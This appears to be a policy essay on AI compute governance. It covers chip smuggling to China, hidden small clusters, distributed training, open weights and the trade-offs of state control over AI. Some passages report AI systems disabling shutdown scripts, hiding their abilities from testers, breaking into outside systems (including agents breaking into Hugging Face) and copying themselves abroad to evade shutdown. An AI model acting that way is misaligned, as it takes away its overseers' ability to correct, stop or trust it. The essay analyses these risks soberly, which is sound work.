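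In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and he pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Prosecutors allege that the people involved deceived company auditors and government inspectors about where the servers were. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five prosecutions, including this one. A Taiwanese broker in the Super Micro case pleaded guilty in November and agreed to testify if asked. The co-founder is due in court in May 2027. In another of the five cases, a court excluded key evidence.

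On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, over servers worth more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the indictment covers sales to the Chinese government of servers supposedly meant for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips at a price of $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. No court has yet tested these accusations.

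The arrest came about two years after the alleged shipments, which took place mainly in 2023 and 2024. The Megaspeed inquiry was also slow. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the US government blacklisted it only in November 2026, after investigating for more than two years, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. A prosecution may deter the next smuggler, but it does not recover the chips. Any dangerous training run that used them would have ended long before the trial.

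The Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices these exports, had a budget of about $190 million in fiscal year 2025 to police all controlled products. The Super Micro case alone involves servers worth $2.5 billion, about 13 times that budget. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) similarly compares the value of the trade with the money for policing it. The Bureau also had only one export control officer posted abroad to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. One officer cannot regularly visit the data centres of even one of these countries, so the Bureau depends heavily on tips, exporters' paperwork and Nvidia's own checks.

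In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to intervene earlier by requiring exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The department says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", The Vanguard USA reports, though buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Officials can now question a buyer before the chips leave, but they will also have many more applications to read, and false documents may deceive licensing officers as easily as they deceived customs officers.

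American policy on these chips has also been inconsistent. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The same day, the Justice Department revealed an operation against a network that had smuggled Nvidia chips there, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) recounts. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled in the previous two years, though not all of them necessarily arrived. A government that changes its mind about what is dangerous will find it harder to persuade companies, juries and foreign officials to take its export rules seriously.

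China might still be able to find the smuggled chips. Dealers there can sell them legally, and buyers often make little effort to hide. C4ADS, relying partly on Chinese government records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. If Beijing ordered owners to declare their imported chips, it could start with those purchase contracts and the known dealers. But the brokers have already learned to deceive inspectors, and some could sell that service to Chinese customers who wanted to hide chips from Beijing.

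### Which tasks suit a centralised state

China's clearest advantage is that it can close a whole industry quickly once it knows where the facilities are. In June 2021 it stopped a large part of the world's bitcoin mining within weeks. An American administration that tried this would probably have faced lawsuits from mining companies and resistance from the states where they operate. China can also direct several agencies at once, and can impose far harsher punishments than most democracies would on officials who protect companies. These powers would help in an emergency at a known data centre.

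Little evidence suggests that centralisation helps a government discover what its own officials are hiding. Beijing had to send special teams to learn how polluted Hebei was, and a city that misreported a tenth of its electricity use escaped punishment for four years. Officials who fear severe punishment also have more reason to conceal a violation that happened while they were in charge. Much of what is known about chip smuggling comes from journalists, company data and court filings, but China restricts the press and has no independent courts.

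Local resistance exists in the United States too, but it is usually public. Most states have legalised cannabis in some form although federal law forbids it, and the federal government cannot order state police to enforce the ban. A state that wanted to protect an AI company might likewise refuse to help federal agents, who would then know they had to do the work themselves. In China, local officials may appear to cooperate with an inspector while providing false records.

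Neither system has a good record against small illegal operators. China has not eliminated mining, the United States has not stopped chip smuggling, and enforcement in both countries weakened once offenders learned what the authorities looked for. The remedy is probably to collect evidence that local officials and company managers cannot alter. For example, China's grid companies could send meter readings straight to a national regulator. Xiao was able to have the city's electricity reclassified, but the meters would still have shown 220 MW of steady demand.

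## Small clusters, distributed training and copied models

A government can detect an operator whose meter shows 220 MW of steady demand, but it will probably never find every site with only 100 H100s. Whether it needs to find them all depends on what someone can do with so few chips.

### How long a training run takes

A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

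An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second (9.89 × 10^14) in 16-bit arithmetic. A well-run project might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) seconds, which is about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

| Total FLOP | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days | 5 years |
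| 10^25 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years | 50 years |
| 10^26 | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years | 500 years |

According to Epoch AI, developers have economic reasons not to train a model for much longer than nine months, because chips and methods keep improving and a competitor who starts later can finish first. This limits what a small site can do, but the limit depends on how fast chips and methods improve. Rahman (2026) calculates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a run of about two years would make sense if governments sharply slowed that progress. Strict controls would therefore give a hidden site more time to train.

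Satellite searches become unreliable for sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, though a determined government could perhaps find most sites within its borders that have at least 1,000. The table shows that 1,000 chips would take just under ten months to perform 10^25 operations. OpenAI used about twice that much compute for GPT-4, its 2023 model, but developers can now train far more capable models with the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A site with 1,000 H100s could repeat the Kimi training run in 170 days and stay below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations.

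Similarly, in September 2026 the open research project Marin began training a model that uses 23 billion of its weights for each token, on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the total is about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Marin planned to finish the main phase in three months, which would take roughly 800 H100s at 40 per cent use. A charitable foundation donated the computing power. Marin also publishes its code and training logs, so a later developer could skip many of the experiments.

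Some specialised models need even less computation. The American executive order of 2023 set a separate reporting threshold of only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One hundred H100s can perform 10^23 operations in 29 days.

### Falling compute requirements

The compute needed for a given ability falls every year because developers find better algorithms and training data. Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. That figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes the later phases and gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per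 cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The highest estimate, a factor of 60 a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from MIRI, the research institute where Barnett and Rahman work. The paper tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Developers may have trained such a model on a larger model's answers, and the estimate doesn't count the compute used to build the larger model. This makes it a poor measure of progress in algorithms, but a regulator who wants to know how soon latecomers will catch up should take it seriously.

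Comparisons between individual models can be misleading. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier and used about 86 times as much compute. But OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month, using less than a seventh of the compute, so Grok 4 was probably an unusually inefficient model. Epoch AI also calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

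Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today. The number of H100s needed to reach it in a 100-day run would fall as follows.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 29,000 | 9,800 | 3,300 |
| Factor of 10 | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| Factor of 60 | 29,000 | 490 | 8 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the project drops below 10,000 chips within a year. It would fall below a fixed threshold of 10^26 almost immediately. To keep covering models with the same ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold by the same factor every year, and each cut would cover more universities and ordinary companies. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible eventually, for example if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

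The figure of eight chips is hard to believe, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If recent improvements follow the same pattern, a small hidden site will gain less from them than the average suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the study extends its conclusions to 10^23, which is 100,000 times as many. Better data may also matter more than better algorithms, and nobody has shown that small runs benefit less from better data.

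### Training across many sites

An operator who can't hide one large site might link many small ones. The main obstacle is communication between the sites. In an ordinary training run, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model and train on different text. Each group calculates how the weights should change, and the groups must average their results before the next step to keep the copies identical.

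Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over a household connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. For a model with 671 billion weights, each exchange would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges in the run would take about 5,000 years.

Newer methods greatly reduce the traffic between sites. In DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site works alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also round the numbers they send more coarsely, or send only the largest changes. The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Splitting a run among eight sites lowers quality as much as removing a third of the compute, and by a naive extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site to reach the same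 quality.

At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. The best-known run of 2026 falls in the same range, at 4.8 × 10^23 operations by Rahman's estimate. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the resulting model, which has 72 billion weights and was trained over ordinary internet links by participants who could join or leave freely. The model performs about as well as centrally trained models of similar size.

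*ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that about 20 participants trained Covenant-72B, each using eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and compares the model to a good one from 2023 or 2024. The roughly 160 chips would have fitted in one room. The run is good evidence that this method of distributed training works, but little evidence that anyone can use it to gather frontier amounts of compute. Pluralis, a company that develops such methods, spread a run across 330 machines, but its model has only 8.6 billion weights and took about a twentieth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

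The computation used to train models over the internet has grown by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, compared with 5 for frontier training. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble so many chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak speed. That would be enough to train another GPT-4, but not a current frontier model.

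A large company or a state has more money and better connections. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a cluster of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. Each data centre would need about 6 MW, too little to stand out clearly from above. Even if this cost 30 per cent more than a single site, a government that wanted to break an agreement could afford it.

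Splitting a project this way hides it much better from foreign states than from the home government, which starts to have difficulty when the operator uses far smaller sites. Rahman's model suggests that a developer could exceed the existing thresholds using clusters below every proposed reporting limit. In the model, this costs about three times as much as using a single site for 10^25 operations, and the cost rises steeply beyond that. The model relies on experiments with at most 16 sites, so its results for hundreds or thousands are uncertain.

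Training scattered across many sites wastes compute, so it needs more chips in total. A register of chips therefore works better against it than a search for buildings. Scher and Thiergart also prefer to track chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Rahman recommends adding forensic accounting, whistleblower protection and limits on the memory of unregistered clusters. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would help little, because nearly all of it is encrypted and scattered training may not produce much.

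### Copies and open weights

Once somebody has trained a model, even a much smaller number of chips matters. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single hard disk.

Even a company that wants to delete a model may be unable to prove that it has done so. During training, developers load the weights onto many chips and save checkpoints, so dozens of copies may exist before the model is finished. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Another government would have to trust the company or monitor its computers indefinitely.

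Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model, but they would need 50 years to perform 10^25 operations. They draw about 19 kW, roughly as much as 18 American homes, so no inspector would find them from electricity records. They could serve only a small number of users at once, but that may be enough for a single dangerous project.

Open weights make control harder still, because the developer cannot control copies of the model after releasing it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, and that hosts range from Amazon and Microsoft to small specialist firms. A government could order domestic hosts to stop, which would end most commercial use in the country. The order would not affect hosts abroad or people who had already downloaded the model.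 Users can also modify an open model, including its trained refusals of dangerous requests.

Open models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored as well as the best public closed model had 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gap is probably larger, since companies may have had stronger models that they had not yet released.

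The gap also varies by ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer delay for hacking skills, which matter more to a government worried about misuse. Even so, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

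In June 2026 a US government order made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5. Less than five months later, on 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher overall than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Kimi may still be worse at hacking. But if the government had kept Fable offline because of its general ability, the restriction would have lost much of its purpose by November, and an order to Anthropic could not have withdrawn Kimi.

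### Systems that move abroad

A person can carry a model across a border, and a sufficiently capable AI system might copy itself. Barnett describes future systems that could obtain computing power, install their weights on new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. Developers have begun to take precautions. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without internet access.

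Once a copy runs in another country, the home government can no longer cut its power or send police to the building. It has to persuade the host government to act, or pressure a cloud company that does business in both countries. If copies run in ten countries, it needs cooperation in all ten, and one refusal may be enough to keep the system running. A centralised state has no advantage here, because its authority over grid companies and local officials ends at the border.

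The system would still depend on machines that somebody owns and pays for. A copy on a few chips can do only limited work. To do more, it would need more chips, whose owner might notice the missing capacity or an unpaid bill. Barnett also accepts that a system could spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. The worst case is a system that can both spread and do serious damage, and the only dependable measure against it is to stop the weights from leaving.

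### How much time control of large sites buys

Defenders of state control can reply that the most capable systems still come from enormous sites. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that the Colossus 2 system now combines 550,000 accelerators. Nobody could hide a system that size from the government of its host country.

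A hidden developer would also need more compute than the final training run takes. Epoch AI found that final runs made up a small share of research compute at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments and other development work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls a shortage of compute a huge handicap, though developers can partly make up for it by using compute more efficiently.

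The leading open models also come from companies with known addresses. A government that controls those companies can forbid them to publish a model, as long as it acts before the release. China could do this to Moonshot, and the United States to Amazon. Neither government can stop the other's companies from publishing, except indirectly by restricting their access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that tighter American rules on renting chips may have delayed releases by the Chinese developer Zhipu, and that the gap between Chinese and Western models could widen to about nine months. That forecast reflects both chip controls and better defences against copying by distillation.

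The formula gives a rough estimate of how much time a government could gain by closing every site above a certain size. Suppose a hidden project just below the limit trained for nine months. With 1,000 H100s, it could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. The table shows how long it would take for computing requirements to fall enough for such a project to match a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train today, as Grok 4 did.

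| Yearly fall in compute needed | Hidden site of 1,000 H100s | Hidden site of 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 3.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Factor of 10 | 1.7 years | 9 months |
| Factor of 60 | 1 year | 5 months |

Finding smaller sites would therefore delay a hidden developer by seven months to two years. The delay would be longer if the developer needed many experiments, or if closing the large sites also slowed research into efficiency. All these figures hold only if nobody steals or publishes the stronger model's weights, because either would end the delay within hours.

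How useful the delay is depends on the danger. If the worry is a system more capable than any other, a government can concentrate on the developers with the most compute, because improvements in efficiency also help them stay ahead. But a model's ability to help make a biological weapon remains dangerous even once it takes little compute to achieve, so the government has to use the extra months to prepare vaccines, repair software or improve its tracking of chips. Barnett warns that nobody can predict how much compute a dangerous ability will take, so officials may not know how many months they have left.

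## Whether state control lowers or raises the risk from AI

A government that gains a year or two by closing large sites can use the time to make AI safer or to overtake a rival. It may instead prefer to leave the sites open. The powers it needs to stop an AI project have other uses, and whether they lower or raise risk depends on which danger is considered.

In a loss of control, the AI system itself does the harm. In misuse by individuals, a criminal or terrorist gets harmful help from a model. In misuse by the state, officials use AI, or their authority over it, to repress people or stay in power.

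### Stopping a project and slowing a race at home

State power is most clearly useful when a known system starts doing something dangerous and its owner hesitates to shut it down. The owner loses revenue while the system is offline, but most of the harm may fall on other people. Within hours, the June 2026 order overcame Anthropic's reluctance to take Fable offline. But the order is poor evidence that state control lowers risk, because nobody has shown that Fable would have done serious harm if it had stayed online.

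Companies may also want to slow down but be afraid to do so alone. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, illustrates the problem in a 2026 essay with two countries that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One country believes the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds the system first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither hurries. It will want to hurry if it expects its rival to hurry, but if it expects its rival to wait, it will do better to wait too, because hurrying would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent.

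The same reasoning applies to two companies in one country, where a regulator can hold back both. Carlsmith would bar them from proceeding until a neutral body had certified that they met clear safety standards, and is fairly optimistic that governments could enforce such a rule at home. The percentages are only an illustration. A company that thinks the danger is tiny would hurry whatever its competitor did, and would slow down only if forced to.

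Delay also has drawbacks. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying its future through something unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war. A safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both risks. On these figures, a year's delay must lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much future generations count.

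Suppose safety research during a two-year delay cut that risk from 10 to 8 per cent. That 2-point reduction would exceed both the 0.2 points of added risk from other causes and the 1.5 per cent of people who died in the meantime. If nobody did the research, the delay would still bring the deaths and the added risk, with no reduction to offset them.

### Limiting misuse by individuals

Governments can make companies identify their customers, test models before release and keep weapons research out of the training data, and they can prosecute offenders. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026) reports that two people in Shanghai who had developed an AI app that produced obscene content for profit received prison sentences, one of four years and the other of 18 months. Both have appealed.

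The article also reports that police in Jiangsu province detained a man for using AI to spread a false claim that two officials had been punished for disciplinary offences. Many countries have laws against harmful falsehoods. But when the same authorities define misuse, investigate it and control the press, they can treat embarrassing an official as a safety problem.

Strict rules on content do not guarantee that a model is safe in other ways. Geopolitical Monitor (2026) cites a test in which R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, blocked none of the harmful prompts. In another test, researchers got it to write malware and give instructions for making explosives and toxins. American models were also vulnerable, but none did as badly. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so no regulator could recall it.

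A defender of state control could reply that Chinese regulators had the power to demand better tests but asked for the wrong ones. That is a good reason to give regulators different instructions, though a defender who argues this concedes that the power alone did not make the model safe.

### What Chinese leaders say about losing control

A ruling party that tolerates no rivals has its own reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls. If Chinese leaders fear this enough, they may restrain AI without pressure from voters or courts.

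Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI in April 2025, at the Politburo's first study session on the technology since 2018. He called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. These remarks come from the state news agency's summary, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

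In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. One of them, TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the framework, including that terrorists could learn to make biological or chemical weapons. The framework recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, its drafters also considered a sudden leap in intelligence, after which an AI system might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power.

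The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer say China's binding AI rules have mainly been meant to control political content, and that Chinese leaders still give development more weight than risk. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards only four months after the framework's first version.

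Binding measures have followed slowly. China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20, quoted in Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*, commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, but sets no specific duty for developers. In guidelines issued in May, three agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

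The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. According to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, an official of the state planning agency said in November that the agency was speeding up legislation on the development and use of AI models, and that companies should disclose safety risks and incidents.

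Official descriptions of the danger have become more specific. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into outside systems to improve a test score. The committee wants AI to stay under human control at all times, but it also calls innovation the first priority.

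The most concrete new rules concern exports. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that on 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed banning the export of AI that is very good at running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. Models trained with at least 10^26 operations would need an export licence. Both measures are still proposals, but a duty to register such transfers took effect immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

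The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the proposed export controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The proposal covers only exports, so a Chinese company could still build a self-copying system and a Chinese agency could use it in China.

Fear may also make leaders speed up AI development. In September 2026, China's state security minister warned that American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure. That is an argument for better defences, but also for having equally capable models. When the heads of American AI companies called for slower development, the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of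 AI escaping human control*.

CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concludes from Xi's remarks in November 2025 that he regards AI more as a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet. Chinese officials' warnings about AI still seem sincere, since officials keep adding detail to them in documents meant mainly for Chinese readers. But no Chinese authority is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model because it might escape control.

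### Using the same powers to go faster

In the same speech in April 2025, Xi called on China to win superiority in AI, concentrate on advanced chips and plan its computing infrastructure as a whole. Article 20 similarly promotes computing power alongside risk monitoring. In October 2026, the Party and cabinet issued guidelines calling for both emergency-response systems for AI and a state-led "new nationwide system" to speed up important technologies, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026).

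A government that can order data centres to stop can probably also order them to work on one project. If China pooled 500,000 of its roughly two million H100-equivalents and ran them at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. That is roughly 300 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 and more than three times as many as xAI used for Grok 4. Such a project could considerably raise the risk of losing control of AI, because its developers would be under political pressure to succeed while working with a system whose abilities were unfamiliar.

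Pooling the chips would be difficult. They are of many different designs and spread over several provinces, and MERICS doubts that China can coordinate its computing centres as planned. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* also describes how Chinese policy, unlike American policy, emphasises spreading AI through the economy more than building the most general system possible. A state with those priorities might use its chips for factories and hospitals and never start the giant project.

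The United States has similar powers. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to demand reports from AI developers, also lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. An administration convinced it was in a race could use that power to get chips for a national project.

### Concentrated power and the missing regulator

Carlsmith's main worry about restraining AI is that it may concentrate power, but ordinary domestic regulation does not have to. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies can compete under its rules. An AI regulator could likewise examine each company's safety case, keep its trade secrets confidential, and approve or refuse the next stage of development without controlling any model.

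The danger grows if a government merges the developers into a single project, or if one country uses military supremacy to impose restraint on the others. Carlsmith sees strong international pressure in this direction, because rivals have no neutral body they would trust with their secrets. Whoever judges whether a project is safe may then also come to control it.

A centralised state that builds a frontier model itself may struggle to regulate it. The developer and the regulator answer to the same leaders, who have probably told both that the project must succeed. An inspector who wanted to stop the project would have to overrule those leaders.

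Democracies have made this mistake too. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave civil regulation to a separate agency. Congress could do this because it was independent of the commission. But Congress left the government's nuclear weapons plants largely to regulate themselves, even though self-regulation had already allowed serious contamination at sites such as Hanford in Washington state.

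Carlsmith accepts that uncontrolled AI development can also concentrate power, in companies as well as governments. A company far ahead of its competitors might gain great economic and political influence with no public mandate. Slowing such a company down would give legislatures time to adapt. Defenders of state control are right that weak regulation does not keep power dispersed, but state control solves the problem only if the regulator does not gain the same power itself.

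### Surveillance and repression

To enforce AI rules, a government needs to know who has computers and what they do with them. Watching a few hundred large data centres intrudes on very few people, but as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, the government has to watch smaller sites, and eventually ordinary businesses and researchers. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be sure nobody was secretly improving algorithms would be much more frightening than monitoring chips.

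China's treatment of Xinjiang shows how a state can abuse such information. According to The Ideas Letter, the authorities there combined police records with facial recognition, phone tracking and biometric data, and an algorithmic system sorted people for prison, indoctrination or surveillance. By some estimates, the authorities detained up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han people.

That campaign began in 2016, before today's AI models existed, so it did not depend on control over AI computing. State control would make things worse mainly by letting officials reserve the most capable models for the police and deny them to journalists, lawyers and opposition groups. A state that licensed every large model could also require each one to report its users' political questions. Limiting the regulator to facts about computing and forbidding it to collect conversations would reduce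 this danger, and the regulator could still stop a training run.

### Shutdowns for political ends and by attackers

Governments have often used their power over communications for political ends, as Uganda did when it suspended the internet two days before an election. Officials could similarly switch off a chatbot that helped people organise protests or gave unwelcome answers about a minister. They could also threaten a company with a shutdown to get favours, which would leave no public record.

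An attacker might also seize the state's power to control AI. In December 2015, hackers took over the remote controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. In 2024, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and copied some information connected with court-ordered surveillance. In both cases, the intruders used access that the companies had built for legitimate purposes.

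A single system that could stop every data centre in a country would be an even more attractive target. Chinese officials already recognise part of this problem in Framework 3.0, where TC260 warns that flaws or back doors in the platforms that schedule computing jobs could let someone steal weights, hijack training runs or interrupt computation. The more sites a government connects to such a platform, the more damage one intrusion can do. Separate shutdown controls at each site would be slower to use, but an attacker would have to break into them one at a time.

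### Hidden accidents and misled leaders

Engineers make dangerous technology safer partly by learning from small accidents. In 1975, an accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant revealed weaknesses in the reactor's design. The Soviet authorities did not properly inform the operators of similar reactors, including the one at Chernobyl that exploded in 1986. If an AI laboratory's model disabled a shutdown script, the incident would be a similarly important warning for other laboratories, but the laboratory's managers might have similar reasons to keep quiet.

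Severe punishment can strengthen the reasons to hide failures. Under the October guidelines, Chinese officials can be held accountable for major losses caused by blind investment. This may deter waste, but it also gives an official who has backed a failing AI project a reason to hide the failure. At least one of the incidents in Framework 3.0 closely resembles OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which became public because the American companies disclosed it.

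Private companies conceal problems too. Boeing learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert did not work on most of its 737 MAX aircraft, but told American regulators only after a crash in October 2018. Journalists and congressional investigators later helped reveal the company's failures. An open system has the advantage of giving outsiders more ways to expose secrets, and China's new rules on reporting cyber incidents do not provide those.

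The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace made a related argument in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022). Autocrats lack the information that elections, a free press and open protest provide, and may hope AI can replace it. But censorship and fear distort the data the AI learns from. The AI may then confirm the leaders' mistaken beliefs, and policies based on those beliefs may produce still more misleading data.

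The Ideas Letter suggests the opposite, describing large-scale surveillance as a way for the Chinese state to see what angers people and how grievances spread. Both accounts can be right about different kinds of data. An electricity meter records consumption whatever the customer thinks of the government, and automatic air monitors gave Beijing better figures than local officials did. But someone who fears the police will not write an honest opinion online.

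The most important information for AI safety may be the less reliable kind. Leaders need to know whether engineers have private doubts about a model and whether the model is hiding its abilities. If it passes its official tests and nobody dares to voice doubts, leaders may sincerely believe that they have it under control.

### How the effects differ by danger

The effects pull in different directions, and nobody has measured them on a common scale. The table gives a judgement of the likely balance.

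| Danger | How state control helps | How it can do harm | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Stops known projects and holds back competing companies together | Speeds up a state project and hides its accidents | Lowers risk if the state regulates others, may raise it if the state is racing |
| Misuse by individuals | Restricts dangerous models and punishes offenders | Creates a shutdown system that attackers can seize | Lowers risk until capable open models spread |
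| Misuse by the state | Little, unless other institutions can restrain officials | Lets officials decide who may use AI and for what | Raises risk, most of all where courts and the press are weak |

People who disagree about state control often worry about different dangers. Someone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years may accept a powerful regulator as the smaller risk, while someone who thinks that unlikely will see a permanent increase in state power with very little benefit. Carlsmith takes both risks seriously and warns that preventing a lasting dictatorship may sometimes conflict with preventing an AI catastrophe.

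### Safeguards

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses, which end a power after a set time unless lawmakers renew it. A sunset clause limits the damage if officials come to rely on an emergency power. But the power may lapse just when the country needs it, as could happen with the Defense Production Act. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the renewal date well before the power expires.

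Suppose three bodies each hold a key to a shutdown system, and any two keys can trigger a shutdown. If each body has an independent 5 per cent chance of abusing its key or losing it to an attacker, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.7 per cent. If each also has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, an emergency shutdown fails about 0.7 per cent of the time. Requiring all three keys would make abuse very unlikely, but an emergency shutdown would fail about 14 per cent of the time.

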